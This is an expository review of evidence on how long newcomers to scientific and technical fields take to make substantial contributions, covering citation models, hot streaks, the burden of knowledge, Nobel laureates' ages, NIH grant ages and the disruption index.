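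Productivity did change. Physicists ranked in the top 5% by their best paper almost tripled their yearly output over their careers, while the others increased theirs only modestly. This is evidence for some kind of experience effect, but a much weaker one than the lag equation assumes. If each paper has the same chance of success and a future star starts out writing a third as many papers a year as at their peak, that newcomer counts as a third of an established researcher from the beginning. In the equation, a newcomer counts as nothing until year *c* and as a full researcher afterwards.

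These careers start at the first publication, so they exclude any earlier years of training. The sample also includes only people whose careers lasted at least two decades, and Sinatra and colleagues point out that it leaves out young scientists who published a few papers and left. The results therefore concern newcomers who went on to join the core, whose early papers were fewer than their later ones but no worse.

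A rise in output may not reflect learning either. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* followed 12,611 American academics from five years before they received tenure, a permanent post, to five years after. Output rose steeply before tenure, then levelled off or fell. This change came at tenure whether people received it six or fourteen years after the doctorate. If experience had driven the rise, output should have depended on years since the doctorate instead. After tenure, output stayed high in laboratory subjects, where professors work with large teams of students and junior researchers, and fell in mathematics, economics and sociology, where they mostly don't. Incentives and staff seem to explain a good deal of senior researchers' higher productivity.

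The academics also generally wrote fewer highly cited papers per year after tenure than before, and these made up a smaller share of their papers. The study counted a paper as highly cited if it was in the top 5% for its field and year. This exception to the random-impact rule conflicts with the idea that people need long experience to do their best work. However, academics were also more likely to try something new after tenure, and riskier work may be less likely to become highly cited.

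### The personal factor Q

If all papers had the same chance of success, the only advantage that one scientist could have over another would be writing more of them. Sinatra and colleagues found that this was not enough to reproduce their data, because some physicists were consistently cited more than others with equally long publication lists. They proposed that the impact of a paper is

*c*₁₀ = *Q* × *p*

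where *c*₁₀ is the paper's citations after ten years, *Q* is a constant for each scientist, and *p* is the luck of the project. Everyone draws *p* from the same distribution. A physicist with a high *Q* gets more out of any given project, but still needs a lucky one to produce a famous paper.

Luck explained much more of the variation in citations between papers than *Q* did. On a logarithmic scale, *p* had a variance of 0.93 and *Q* a variance of 0.21, so *Q* accounts for about 18% of the variation. A physicist one standard deviation above average in *Q* can expect about 1.6 times the usual citations for each paper, while a project one standard deviation luckier than average gets about 2.6 times.

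Over a whole career, though, luck averages out while differences in *Q* remain. In the model, a scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect 30 citations for the best one, while a scientist with a *Q* of 10 can expect 250 for the best of the same number. Doubling the number of papers adds seven citations to the low-*Q* scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the high-*Q* scientist's. *And, not or* gives more weight to quantity. When it scrambled the citation counts among each author's papers, the relationship between writing more papers and having a better best paper hardly changed, as we would expect if more papers simply give an author more chances at a high citation count. The two findings are compatible, since extra papers help everyone but help most when an author's typical paper is already good.

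The claim about core researchers depends mostly on whether *Q* rises with experience. Sinatra and colleagues estimated *Q* separately for the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the difference was no bigger than chance would produce. This is strong evidence that established researchers don't keep getting better at choosing and executing projects, but weaker evidence about newcomers. The first half of such a career contains at least 25 papers, so if a scientist struggled with the first five and then improved, those five would hardly affect the average for that half.

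*Q* may reflect something other than ability. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know how much it depends on education or institution, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected them. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, used a model with no talent parameter. In it, scientists copy many of their references from other papers, and are more likely to copy a reference if its author already has many citations. He simulated 1,000 identical scientists with 25 papers each. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had written three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If citations were completely random, the chance of this would be about 0.2%.

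Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues calculated one of their comparison curves incorrectly, which made the model without *Q* look worse than it is. He found that correcting the curve narrows the gap between the models a lot, although the *Q* model still fits better. He doesn't think copying explains all citations, since winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are far more common among the most cited mathematicians than would be expected by chance.

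Simkin's simulation has every scientist publish all 25 papers at the start, so it can't show how citations change over a career. If a growing reputation attracted citations in the way he describes, we might expect people's later papers to do better than their early ones, but the random-impact rule suggests that they don't. To be consistent with both findings, reputation would have to increase citations to old and new papers alike.

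### Recent tests

The most demanding recent test, *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, measures a software package's success by how many other packages come to depend on it. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and held out half of the contributors to confirm the results. If timing were random, a contributor's most successful package would have come, on average, 56.2% of the way through their sequence of packages. In the held-out half, it came at 55.0%. This small lean towards early work was larger in longer careers, and the researchers suggest that early projects had more attention or less competition. If developers had needed years of practice to do important work, their most successful packages should have come later than under random timing.

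To separate permanent personal differences from momentum, the same study measured how similar the success of two works by the same person is, depending on how many other works come between them. Permanent differences should make even distant works similar, whereas momentum, the effect of a recent success, should fade as the works get further apart. In the main analysis, permanent differences explained about a fifth of the similarity and momentum the rest.

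That division is poorly supported. The records of which packages depended on which have a gap from January 2020 to August 2022, and filling it by interpolation made success look smoother than it was. Without the interpolated values, the permanent share rose to about 35% in one half of the sample and to 100% in the other. The study gives good evidence that lasting differences exist, but its estimate of how much they matter compared with momentum is unreliable.

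*Top performers and top journals* (2026), a study of concentration in scientific publishing, found that differences between individuals were secondary once its model accounted for discipline and period. But it had only 264,283 observations of 144,314 scientists, an average of fewer than two each, which is very little data for detecting a lasting trait. It also found that extremely few scientists published in all the periods it covered.

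Even if *Q* is real, it may be impossible to see in a newcomer. Sinatra and colleagues used people's first 20 papers to forecast their later h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of a person's papers have at least *h* citations each. The later h-index fell within the predicted range for 71% of scientists, but someone with 20 papers is hardly new. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, discusses a study of forecasts based on the h-index itself, which look better than they are because the index can never fall. The study found that accuracy dropped sharply when predicting only the increase, and was almost nonexistent for early-career researchers. A field that wants more high-*Q* researchers may therefore have to recruit many people and wait to see who they are, so good researchers would be recognised late even if they were good from the start.

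### Hot streaks

In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that a scientist's typical performance changes over a career, whereas the *Q* model treats it as fixed. They studied 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists, measuring success by auction prices, audience ratings and citations. Each of a person's three biggest hits appeared at a random point in the career, but the three appeared close together. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as they would be by chance.

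To explain this, Liu and colleagues proposed that people have hot streaks, in which their performance jumps to a higher level for a while before falling back. They fitted the model to each career and found at least one hot streak for 90% of the scientists. About two thirds of those had only one. The streaks started at a random point in the sequence of papers and had a median length of 4.8 years, about a fifth of a typical career. The scientists didn't write more papers than usual during them.

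So researchers' performance does change, but not as we would expect if experience drove the change. Skill built up over years should not disappear after five years. Liu and colleagues also tried models in which performance rises gradually to a mid-career peak, but these didn't match real careers. The streaks also don't seem to come from one famous paper drawing attention to the next few, because the biggest hit was as likely to come before the second biggest as after it. The researchers don't know what causes the streaks. They say a streak may come from a groundbreaking idea that takes several papers to exploit or from a fruitful collaboration, and they suspect a combination of causes.

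Hot streaks make a field's core look more permanent than it is. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers each spend a fifth of their careers on a streak, at different times. In any one year, about 200 will be producing an outsized share of the important work. Ten years later there will again be about 200, but most will be different people. Someone who identified the core from the past five years of citations, and assumed that its members had always been better than everyone else and would remain so, would be wrong on both counts. Newcomers to such a field don't have to catch up with the core in ability, because its members are just the researchers currently on a streak.

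The view that streaks alone explain the differences between scientists contradicts the evidence that some differences last, and it is more natural to combine the two explanations. Liu and colleagues found that scientists whose typical work was better also did better during their streaks, although the less successful gained slightly more. Neither their typical performance nor their performance during streaks depends on how long they have been in the field.

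All of these patterns come from comparing careers. *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (2026) points out that researchers make careers comparable by adjusting impact and productivity across fields and cohorts, and that the patterns' generality depends on removing whatever is specific to a field. The software study, for instance, scores each piece of work against others from the same year and the same software community. If everyone who entered a young field had to spend its first five years working out the basic methods, their early work would score well against equally weak work, and the data would not show the field's slow start.

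## How long newcomers take to make a substantial contribution

Scientists may take years to write their first paper, even if their early papers are as good as their later ones. Most evidence about this delay is indirect, because it is easy to date a patent, a paper or a prize but hard to tell when somebody started learning a subject.

### The parts of the delay

A newcomer has to learn what is already known in the field, learn to choose good problems, do the work and get it published. The two kinds of learning overlap. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) suggests that broad knowledge makes inventors better at judging which ideas are feasible and how much each would achieve. Newcomers may therefore gain some good judgement by studying, though they presumably learn some of it from supervisors and failed projects too.

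Inventors may spend only a fairly small part of the delay working on the invention itself. Jones found that, among people who applied for an American patent in 1975 and later received another, about 80% made their next application within three years. They could have been working on several inventions at once, so we can't infer how long each one took. But if a newcomer needs ten years to produce a first patent, they probably spend most of that time learning. This may not be true in subjects where one experiment takes a decade.

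Publication then adds a further delay. American patents took about two years on average to go from application to grant. Recognition can take much longer. Luiggi notes in *Aging Geniuses* that Einstein was 26 when he published his paper on the photoelectric effect and won the Nobel Prize for it 16 years later. Other physicists could use the idea as soon as the paper appeared, so the wait for the prize did not slow the field.

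### Where the clock starts and stops

The length of the delay depends on when the count starts. A biologist might publish a first paper at 26, finish a doctorate at 28, move to a new field at 35 and publish an important result there at 38. The delay is then 38 years from birth, 12 from the first paper, 10 from the doctorate and 3 from entry to the field. Two studies could therefore report delays of 10 years and 3 years for the same person.

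In the lag equation, the lag should start when a person joins the headcount. A field that counts its doctoral students will therefore have a longer lag than an identical field that counts only people with doctorates.

Every starting point for measuring the delay has drawbacks. Age is easy to compare across countries and centuries, but it includes childhood, so if people start university a year later, the subject will seem to take a year longer to learn. A doctorate requires original research, as Jones points out, so some people make an important contribution before they receive one. The first paper appears in any large database of publications, and *Evolution of Research Method Usage Across the Academic Careers* (2026) cites a study of professors in Quebec that found it a better measure of academic age than the year of the doctorate. Clancy, in *Age and the Impact of Innovations*, describes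 a study of about seven million biomedical articles that used the first paper because the researchers did not know the authors' ages. But counting from the first paper leaves out all the training before it.

Counting papers from the first publication can make the delay look very short. *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025), a study of more than 28 million articles, found that authors averaged 1.18 papers in the year of their first publication and 1.68 the year after. Output then rose by at most 0.13 papers a year. By this measure, newcomers get most of the way to a normal rate of output within a year. The delay may be even shorter, because someone whose first paper comes out in October has only until December to publish a second that year. But these figures only count papers, and they exclude the time before the first one, which a newcomer may have spent five years preparing for.

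The measured delay also depends on which contribution is counted. Under the random-impact rule, someone who publishes at a steady rate from age 23 to 65 will do their best work at 44 on average, even though they were able to do it at 23. If they had started at 31, the average would be 48. So the average age of great discoveries is much higher than the age at which people become able to make them, and an eight-year delay in starting raises the average by only four years.

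### The burden of knowledge

In Jones's model of the growing burden of knowledge, researchers with more to learn can study for longer or learn a smaller part of the subject.

In the model, each person chooses at birth between ordinary work and research. Researchers also choose an area of application, such as aircraft or drugs, and how much of the knowledge underlying that area to learn. If the area has a depth of knowledge *D*, and a researcher learns a fraction *b* of it, their education costs

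*E* = (*b* × *D*)^*ε*

where *ε* is a positive constant. *D* rises as technology advances. Researchers with broader knowledge have more ideas, but those who crowd into the same speciality have fewer new ones each because they duplicate one another's work. Carrying out an idea takes all the knowledge in the area, so a researcher who knows only part of it needs colleagues who know the rest. The smallest possible team is 1/*b* people, rounded up.

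People choose *b* to maximise their lifetime income after paying for their education. Jones shows that they spend a fixed proportion of that income on education, so as the economy grows and incomes rise, each generation learns more. But it will still know a smaller share of the subject if knowledge deepens faster than education expands. Suppose a subject has 10 units of knowledge and each researcher learns 5. Two people can cover it. If the subject grows to 15 units and the next generation learns 6, each researcher has learned 20% more but knows only 40% of the subject, and an idea now takes three people.

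The model predicts that age at first invention will rise over time but hardly differ between fields, even though deep fields have more to learn. People can enter any field, and they keep moving towards those that are easier to learn or offer good opportunities until crowding has made expected incomes equal everywhere. Because education is a fixed proportion of income in the model, it must then be equal everywhere too. Researchers in deep fields cope by specialising more and forming larger teams, so specialisation and team size should differ between fields as well as rise over time.

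In the basic model, researchers pay for their education at birth and start having ideas immediately. Jones notes that if education takes time as well as money, the predictions about inventors stay the same, but each researcher has fewer years left for research. A growing burden of knowledge can therefore reduce what each person contributes, the yield *k* in the lag equation, whether or not it increases the lag *c*. In a field that specialises quickly enough, the main effect of the burden might be bigger teams.

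Learning may also continue throughout a career. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who must keep absorbing one another's discoveries before they can add to them. In one version, knowledge advances at a speed proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, so quadrupling the field only doubles its speed. The share of working steps each researcher spends advancing the frontier halves, and the rest go to catching up. If real fields behave like this, newcomers to a large, fast-moving field have to catch up with a frontier that advances while they study, and established researchers have to keep catching up too.

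### What the patents showed

Jones tested his predictions on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. Three of the results concern changes over time:

- Age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- The probability that an inventor working alone would switch to a different technology between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade.

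Team size rose in all 36 of the technological categories he examined, the probability of switching fell in 34, and age rose in 29.

He then compared fields. He measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back through the records. Patents with deeper citation histories had larger teams, and the lone inventors who held them were less likely to switch fields. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But age at first invention was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, from furniture to nuclear technology. Even on the largest estimate, patents with one standard deviation more knowledge behind them had first-time inventors who were only 0.1 years older.

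The figure of 29 is less informative than it looks. The records omit patents from before 1975, so to avoid mistaking experienced inventors for new ones, Jones included only people who first appeared after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35. The middle of that range is 30, so any field with first-time inventors spread fairly evenly across it would have an average close to 30. Jones reports that ages stay nearly identical across fields when he uses other age ranges, but any narrow range will hide some of the differences between fields, and this one excludes everyone who files a first patent at 40. The trend over time is more convincing than the average itself because the age range stayed the same throughout.

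The inventors whose ages he could find were also unusual. Patents don't record birth dates, so he searched for inventors by name and postcode on a website of American birthdays and found 56,281, only about 7.5% of American inventors. Patents generally listed a postcode only if the inventor had not yet assigned the rights to anyone, so the sample favours people who worked independently at least once.

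Jones admits that each trend could have another cause, but argues that they are hard to explain together without a growing burden. If people study for longer and the subject isn't getting deeper, they should end up knowing more of it. That is a good argument if longer education means more learning. But students might stay longer because employers demand more qualifications, while a larger research workforce lets everyone specialise more narrowly. Education would then lengthen and expertise would narrow even if the subject got no deeper.

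The model may also explain why the number of researchers grew enormously during the twentieth century without speeding up productivity growth. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a forum post that disputes Jones's explanation, suggests that good ideas may instead face more obstacles to becoming products, or that scientific institutions may be wasting the extra money. Productivity figures are consistent with all three explanations, so the argument for a growing burden depends mostly on the evidence about inventors' careers.

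### Great inventions and Nobel Prizes

Patents mostly measure output, since few of them change a field. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) studies more important work by dating the prize-winning research of 544 Nobel laureates and the achievements of 286 inventors from two histories of technology. People made 42% of these contributions in their thirties, 30% in their forties, and only 7% at 26 or younger. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which they made them rose by five or six years, or by about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth.

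Part of this rise could simply be due to an ageing population, since a country with more 50-year-old scientists will have more discoveries by 50-year-olds. Jones therefore modelled the probability that a great achievement came from someone of a given age as proportional to

population share at that age × proportion who have started their active careers × potential once trained

Jones used American census data for the population and estimated the rest from the ages of American laureates and inventors. The average age at which people became active rose from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000. He found no sign of a compensating rise in productivity later in life, and estimates that lifetime potential for great work fell by 30%.

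Of these figures, the starting age of 31 is probably the closest to the delay this report is about, because it marks when people become capable of important work rather than when they do their best work. But Jones inferred it from a curve fitted to a few hundred exceptional careers. He also assumed that talent is unrelated to length of training. If the most gifted people finish training early, ordinary researchers may start later than 31.

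Longer training seems to explain at least some of the change. Nobel laureates' age at their highest degree, nearly always a doctorate, rose by about four years over the century, which is about half of the eight-year rise in starting age. The rest would have to come from something after the doctorate, such as longer periods in junior research posts.

The world wars provide a better test of whether training is necessary. Some future laureates happened to be between their undergraduate and graduate degrees when a war broke out, while others passed that stage in peacetime. Both wars delayed the interrupted students' doctorates by about two years, which suggests that they had to make up the missed training. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two or three years later than expected, but the First World War had little effect on the age of discovery. However,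 people who lived through either war between the ages of 20 and 25 were substantially less likely to make a great discovery between 25 and 30, when the war was over.

Jones considers other reasons why training might have lengthened. People who expect to live longer have more time to benefit from an education, but in 1900 a ten-year-old could already expect to live past 60, and few people make great discoveries after that age. Scientists may also need longer apprenticeships to build the reputations that win grants. This may explain part of the change, but prize-winning economists have become older too, and they rarely need large grants.

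### When old knowledge loses value

The delay can also shrink, and physics in the early twentieth century is the best example. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) compared 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. In all three subjects, the average age at prize-winning work was about 37 before 1905. After 1985 it was 50 in physics, 46 in chemistry and 45 in medicine. These later averages have a margin of error of several years because the period includes few laureates.

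The age at which physicists did their prize-winning work first fell and then rose. The proportion who did it by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923. The proportion who did it by age 40 peaked at 78% in 1934 and had fallen to 19% by 2000. Chemistry and medicine had no such peak. The timing of the peaks in physics fits the development of quantum mechanics, which historians usually date from 1900 to 1927.

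Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. Two years later, at 23, he worked out one of the first complete versions of quantum mechanics. Jones and Weinberg suggest that classical training had become less important. If so, a student could reach the frontier by learning a few new puzzles and skipping much of what older physicists had spent years mastering.

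Citations support this. Leading physics papers cited recent work most heavily, relative to other sciences, around 1935. The shift toward recent work also appears when Jones and Weinberg follow the same physicists over time, so it did not come only from newcomers replacing older physicists. Established researchers were also relying less on older work.

Another explanation is that physics became more theoretical. Theorists in the sample were about 4.4 years younger than experimentalists when they did their prize-winning work, and the share of physics prizes given for theory peaked in 1933. This accounts for part of the shift, but discoveries at a young age also became more common and then less common within each group.

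Each extra year of age at the highest degree went with an increase of only 0.3 years in laureates' age at their prize-winning work. At that rate, finishing a doctorate four years later would raise the age of discovery by just over a year, far less than the observed rises of seven to thirteen years. Jones and Weinberg don't claim to have identified causes. Age at the prize-winning work also varied much more between individuals than across fields or over time. A laureate's field explained about 2.5% of the variation, and changes within fields over time explained about 12%. Even an exact average delay for a field would therefore be a poor predictor of how long a particular newcomer will take.

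### Changing fields

Experienced researchers who change fields already know how to do research, so studying them can show how much of the delay comes from learning a particular subject. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of papers and patents. It measured how far each paper moved from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. A paper that cited the same mix of journals counted as no move, and one that cited entirely different journals counted as the largest possible move.

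The further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. Papers closest to their author's previous work were about one and a half times as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited in their field and year, while those furthest from it were less than half as likely as the average paper. This pivot penalty affects researchers at every career stage. It has grown over the past five decades, as we would expect if knowledge is becoming harder to acquire.

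People might also move because their old research is going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. But the penalty also appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many scientists changed topic because of an outside emergency. Readers in the new field might overlook good work by someone they have never heard of, and this is harder to rule out. The penalty doesn't measure how many years a newcomer needs to recover, so we can't use it to estimate *c*. But it suggests that a field can't avoid the delay just by hiring experienced scientists from elsewhere.

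Staying with one line of research can also reduce a researcher's impact if the field changes. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences before 2013, when neural networks began to displace older statistical methods. After that, papers more similar to their author's earlier work tended to rank lower in citations, by about 1.8 percentile points for every extra 10 points on a 100-point similarity scale. Researchers who changed direction published fewer papers at these conferences for a while, perhaps because they were learning new methods or, in some cases, sending their work to a new conference that the study didn't count.

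This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the machine-learning researchers who adapted stayed in their own field as it changed. They already had colleagues and some relevant skills there, and the old methods they gave up were losing value anyway. A chemist who takes up economics starts without such colleagues or skills and gives up methods that have kept their value.

### The first major grant

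The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) records the age at which scientists first win a major grant to lead their own research. According to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026), the median was about 42 from 2021 to 2025, with a median of 41 for people with a PhD and a few years higher for physicians. Nintil's *Age and Science* gives average ages of 35.7 in 1980 and 43 in 2016 for a first R01, NIH's standard research grant. Antman, Gorelik and colleagues found that scientists who won their first such grant from NIH's National Cancer Institute between 2010 and 2016 had taken longer after their PhD to do so than those who won theirs between 1996 and 2002.

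The age at which biomedical scientists get their first grant, now 42, depends on how much money is available as well as on when they become productive. *NIH Continues to Support the Best Science Through R01s*, in The Scientist, reports that about 58% of applications succeeded in 1963. The AAU, an association of American research universities, cites an overall success rate of 17% in 2025. If equally good scientists apply once a year and each application has the same chance, they will need an average of 1.7 attempts at the 1963 rate and 5.9 at the 2025 rate. Their first grants would come about four years later at the 2025 rate, even if they were ready at the same age.

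The median age can also stay the same when money suddenly becomes scarce, because it includes only winners and leaves out people who are still applying or have given up. Between 2023 and 2025, the success rate for early-stage researchers fell from 29.8% to 18.5%, and the number of first-time winners fell from 2,465 to 1,735, partly because NIH began paying for more projects in full at the start. The median age was 42 in both 2023 and 2025.

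The funder's rules also affect the age at which scientists win grants. The median age of winners was 33 to 36 for one NIH award for early-career researchers, 43 for the standard R01 and 46 to 49 for another type of grant. The young winners are presumably exceptional, but some scientists are clearly ready to lead research well before 42 when there is a grant meant for them.

Finally, researchers can have important ideas before they lead a laboratory. NIH (2026) defines an early-stage investigator as someone within ten years of their final degree or clinical training who hasn't yet won a major grant. A person could make several important discoveries in someone else's laboratory during those ten years. For those who later win a major grant, the wait for it is better treated as an upper limit on the time they took to make a substantial contribution than as an estimate of that time.

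### Estimates of the delay

The best available estimate for important work is Jones's starting age of 31, though it describes exceptional people. For someone who starts graduate study at 23 and finishes a doctorate at 28, that is eight years after starting and three years after the doctorate. A lag of several years is therefore plausible for a field whose headcount includes doctoral students, but less so for one whose newcomers already have doctorates in the subject. The table compares this estimate with the others.

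| Field and group | Clock starts | Clock stops | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American laureates and great inventors | Birth | Start of active career | About 23 in 1900, 31 in 2000 | Insight, inferred from a model |
| Same group, with graduate study from 23 to 28 | Start of graduate study | Start of active career | About 8 years in 2000 | Insight, inferred from a model |
| Same group, with graduate study from 23 to 28 | Doctorate | Start of active career | About 3 years in 2000 | Insight, inferred from a model |
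| Physics laureates | Birth | Prize-winning work | 37 before 1905, 50 after 1985 | Insight, but best work rather than first |
| Chemistry laureates | Birth | Prize-winning work | 36 before 1905, 46 after 1985 | Insight, but best work rather than first |
| Medicine laureates | Birth | Prize-winning work | 38 before 1905, 45 after 1985 | Insight, but best work rather than first |
| American inventors first appearing at 25 to 35 | Birth | First patent | About 29, rising 0.66 years per decade | Output only |
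| Authors in all sciences | First paper | Most of the early rise in yearly papers | About 1 year | Output only |
| American biomedical scientists | Birth | First major NIH grant | About 42 | Neither: funding and independence |
| Researchers who change fields | Entry to the new field | Recovery from the pivot penalty | Unknown | Insight, through citations |

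## Whether newcomers bring ideas that established researchers miss

Newcomers could produce less than established researchers and still have ideas that nobody else in the field would have. Judging them only by their papers and citations would then undervalue them. Kuhn thought people new to a field were the most likely to overturn its methods, but he had no systematic evidence. Researchers have since looked for evidence in citation patterns and in what happens to a field after a leading scientist dies.

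### The disruption index

Citation counts show how often later authors used a paper, but not whether it sent them in a new direction. The disruption index tries to capture the change of direction by checking whether those authors also cite the earlier work that the paper built on. If they don't, the paper has presumably replaced its sources as the place to start. The index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

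where all three letters count papers published in a set period afterwards, often five years. *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper.

Suppose that 40 later papers cite a paper but not its sources, 10 cite it along with its sources, and 50 cite only the sources. Its score is (40 − 10)/100, or 0.3. If the 40 and the 10 were swapped, the score would be −0.3, which would suggest that the paper had strengthened an existing line of work. Scores can range from −1 to 1, but most papers are far from either extreme. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) give an average of 0.040 for papers in general and 0.131 for Nobel-winning ones in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*.

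The score also depends on what the paper's authors chose to cite. In every row of this table, 50 later papers cite the paper.

| Case | *F* | *B* | *R* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.30 |
| The paper cites obscure work that few others use | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| The paper has a longer reference list, so more later papers cite something on it | 40 | 10 | 250 | 0.10 |
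| The database has lost the paper's references | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The research could be identical in all four cases.

### Teams of beginners

Kamal and Baten used the index to test whether newcomers' papers are more disruptive. They counted an author as a beginner in the calendar year of their first publication, early-career for the next ten years, and senior after that. They studied 28 million articles published between 1971 and 2020 from SciSciNet, a public database of scientific publications.

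Papers with a higher share of beginners tended to rank higher for disruption, with a correlation of 0.11. The correlation was −0.07 for the share of senior authors and almost zero for the share of early-career authors. The correlation for beginners held in all 146 disciplines with enough papers to test, and it grew from 0.07 in the 1970s to 0.14 in the 2010s.

The result is very consistent but small. A correlation of 0.11 means that the share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation in papers' ranks. Kamal and Baten also report correlations as high as 1.0, but these compare the averages of groups of papers. A value of 1.0 means only that average disruption rose with every step up in the share of beginners, even if the increases in disruption were tiny.

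Large teams usually write less disruptive papers than small ones, so the study also compared teams of the same size. Teams with more beginners still tended to write more disruptive papers. The difference was especially large among big teams, so size was less of a disadvantage for teams with more beginners. However, the comparison accounted for team size, decade and field, but not for the length of the papers' reference lists. It also can't show that the beginners caused the difference, as Kamal and Baten acknowledge. For example, supervisors might give new students the speculative projects and keep the safe ones for staff who need results.

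Beginner-heavy teams also cited less popular work than other teams did, although it was no older or newer. Kamal and Baten suggest that beginners explore neglected areas, but beginners might also still be unfamiliar with the standard references. Either way, citing obscure work raises the disruption score by itself, as in the second row of the table, so some of the correlation may come from what beginners read rather than what they discovered.

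A second measure avoids this problem. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, it compares how often earlier papers cited both with how often they would have by chance. Beginner-heavy teams combined journals in more unusual ways. At the cut-off where the gap was largest, the share of papers at least that unusual was about 12 percentage points higher for teams with more than three quarters beginners than for teams with at most a quarter. This is better evidence that beginners draw on different material, though an unusual combination of sources is not necessarily a good idea.

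Beginners' papers were more disruptive with early-career coauthors than with senior ones, and teams of only beginners wrote the most disruptive papers. But among teams with the same share of beginners, those whose other members had written disruptive papers before produced more disruptive work. An experienced coauthor therefore doesn't always make a beginner's work more conventional. The effect may depend on the coauthor, or disruptive scientists may attract adventurous students.

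Papers with more beginners on the team tended to receive fewer citations over ten years. Within the most disruptive tenth of papers, though, greater disruption was associated with more citations only for teams that were at least three-quarters beginners, so some of beginners' unusual work does get noticed despite the lower average.

The study provides little evidence about the delay, because beginners may have trained for years before their first paper. It also can't show who had the idea for a paper that a student wrote with a supervisor.

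### Missing references and longer reference lists

The main dispute about the index is over a different use of it. In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk reported that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that this decline came from bad records. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anybody cites it, and such records became rarer as databases improved. A fault in some plotting software left these papers out of graphs of the scores, but they were still included in the averages.

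Holst and colleagues examined 40 million papers in SciSciNet. About 22% scored exactly 1, and 97% of those had no recorded references. The researchers checked 100 of the originals and found that 93 did have references. Leaving out everything that scored 1 removed the decline for papers and reduced it for patents.

Park and colleagues replied that SciSciNet was an unusually bad dataset for testing this. They found millions of editorials, letters and obituaries in the critics' sample, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* books, none of which would be expected to cite earlier research. Web of Science, the commercial database used in the original study, included 48 of the 100 papers that the critics had checked by hand, and it had recorded references for 45 of those 48. When Park and colleagues excluded papers without references and used SciSciNet's own scores, average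 disruption still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

So the decline seems to remain after the worst records are removed. But the exchange also shows that SciSciNet, the database used in the beginner study, is missing many references. That study probably avoids the most serious error. According to Park and colleagues, SciSciNet's precomputed disruption scores exclude papers with no references. Kamal and Baten used the scores from a later version and discarded papers that had no score, so if that version follows the same rule, their analysis excluded papers with no references.

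Papers with only some of their references missing would still be in the data, and their disruption scores would tend to be too high. Databases also sometimes split one person's papers between two author records, which can make an experienced scientist look like a beginner. If the same papers have both faults, they would create a correlation between beginners and disruption even without any real beginners.

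Another criticism is that the index changes with citation habits. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) points out that reference lists have grown much longer, which pushes scores towards zero, as in the third row of the table. It concludes that the index is unsuitable for comparing periods. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adds that changes in how scholars cite have also distorted the apparent decline.

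In a related argument, Holst and colleagues shuffled citations at random while keeping the number each paper made and received, and found that the average score still fell over time. Park and colleagues answered that the shuffling effectively preserves *R*, so the averages for the real and shuffled data should look alike. When they repeated the test with a version of the index that leaves *R* out, disruption fell in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data. They also cite an analysis of 114 million papers that still found a decline after accounting for missing references and citation inflation.

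Citation inflation is less of a problem when comparing beginners with senior researchers, because the beginners' advantage appeared within every decade. It could still matter if beginners write shorter reference lists than other authors of the same period. For now, the unusual combinations of journals are stronger evidence for a difference in kind than the disruption scores, because the measure of combinations doesn't depend on *R* and can't include papers without references.

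### What happens when a leading scientist dies

If established researchers give their colleagues ideas, the colleagues should do worse after such a researcher dies. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) tested this in *Superstar Extinction*, using 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active. Because nobody could have anticipated the deaths, a later change in the coauthors' output is unlikely to have another cause. The study followed 5,267 coauthors and matched almost all of them with similar scientists whose own eminent coauthor had survived.

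The coauthors' output, counted in papers weighted by the standing of the journal, fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star. Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so the total loss equalled the output of between two and four typical coauthors. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and output never recovered. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors take time to use up the star's last ideas and may not feel the loss until their next grant application. A change in who works in a field can therefore take years to affect its output even when nobody needs training.

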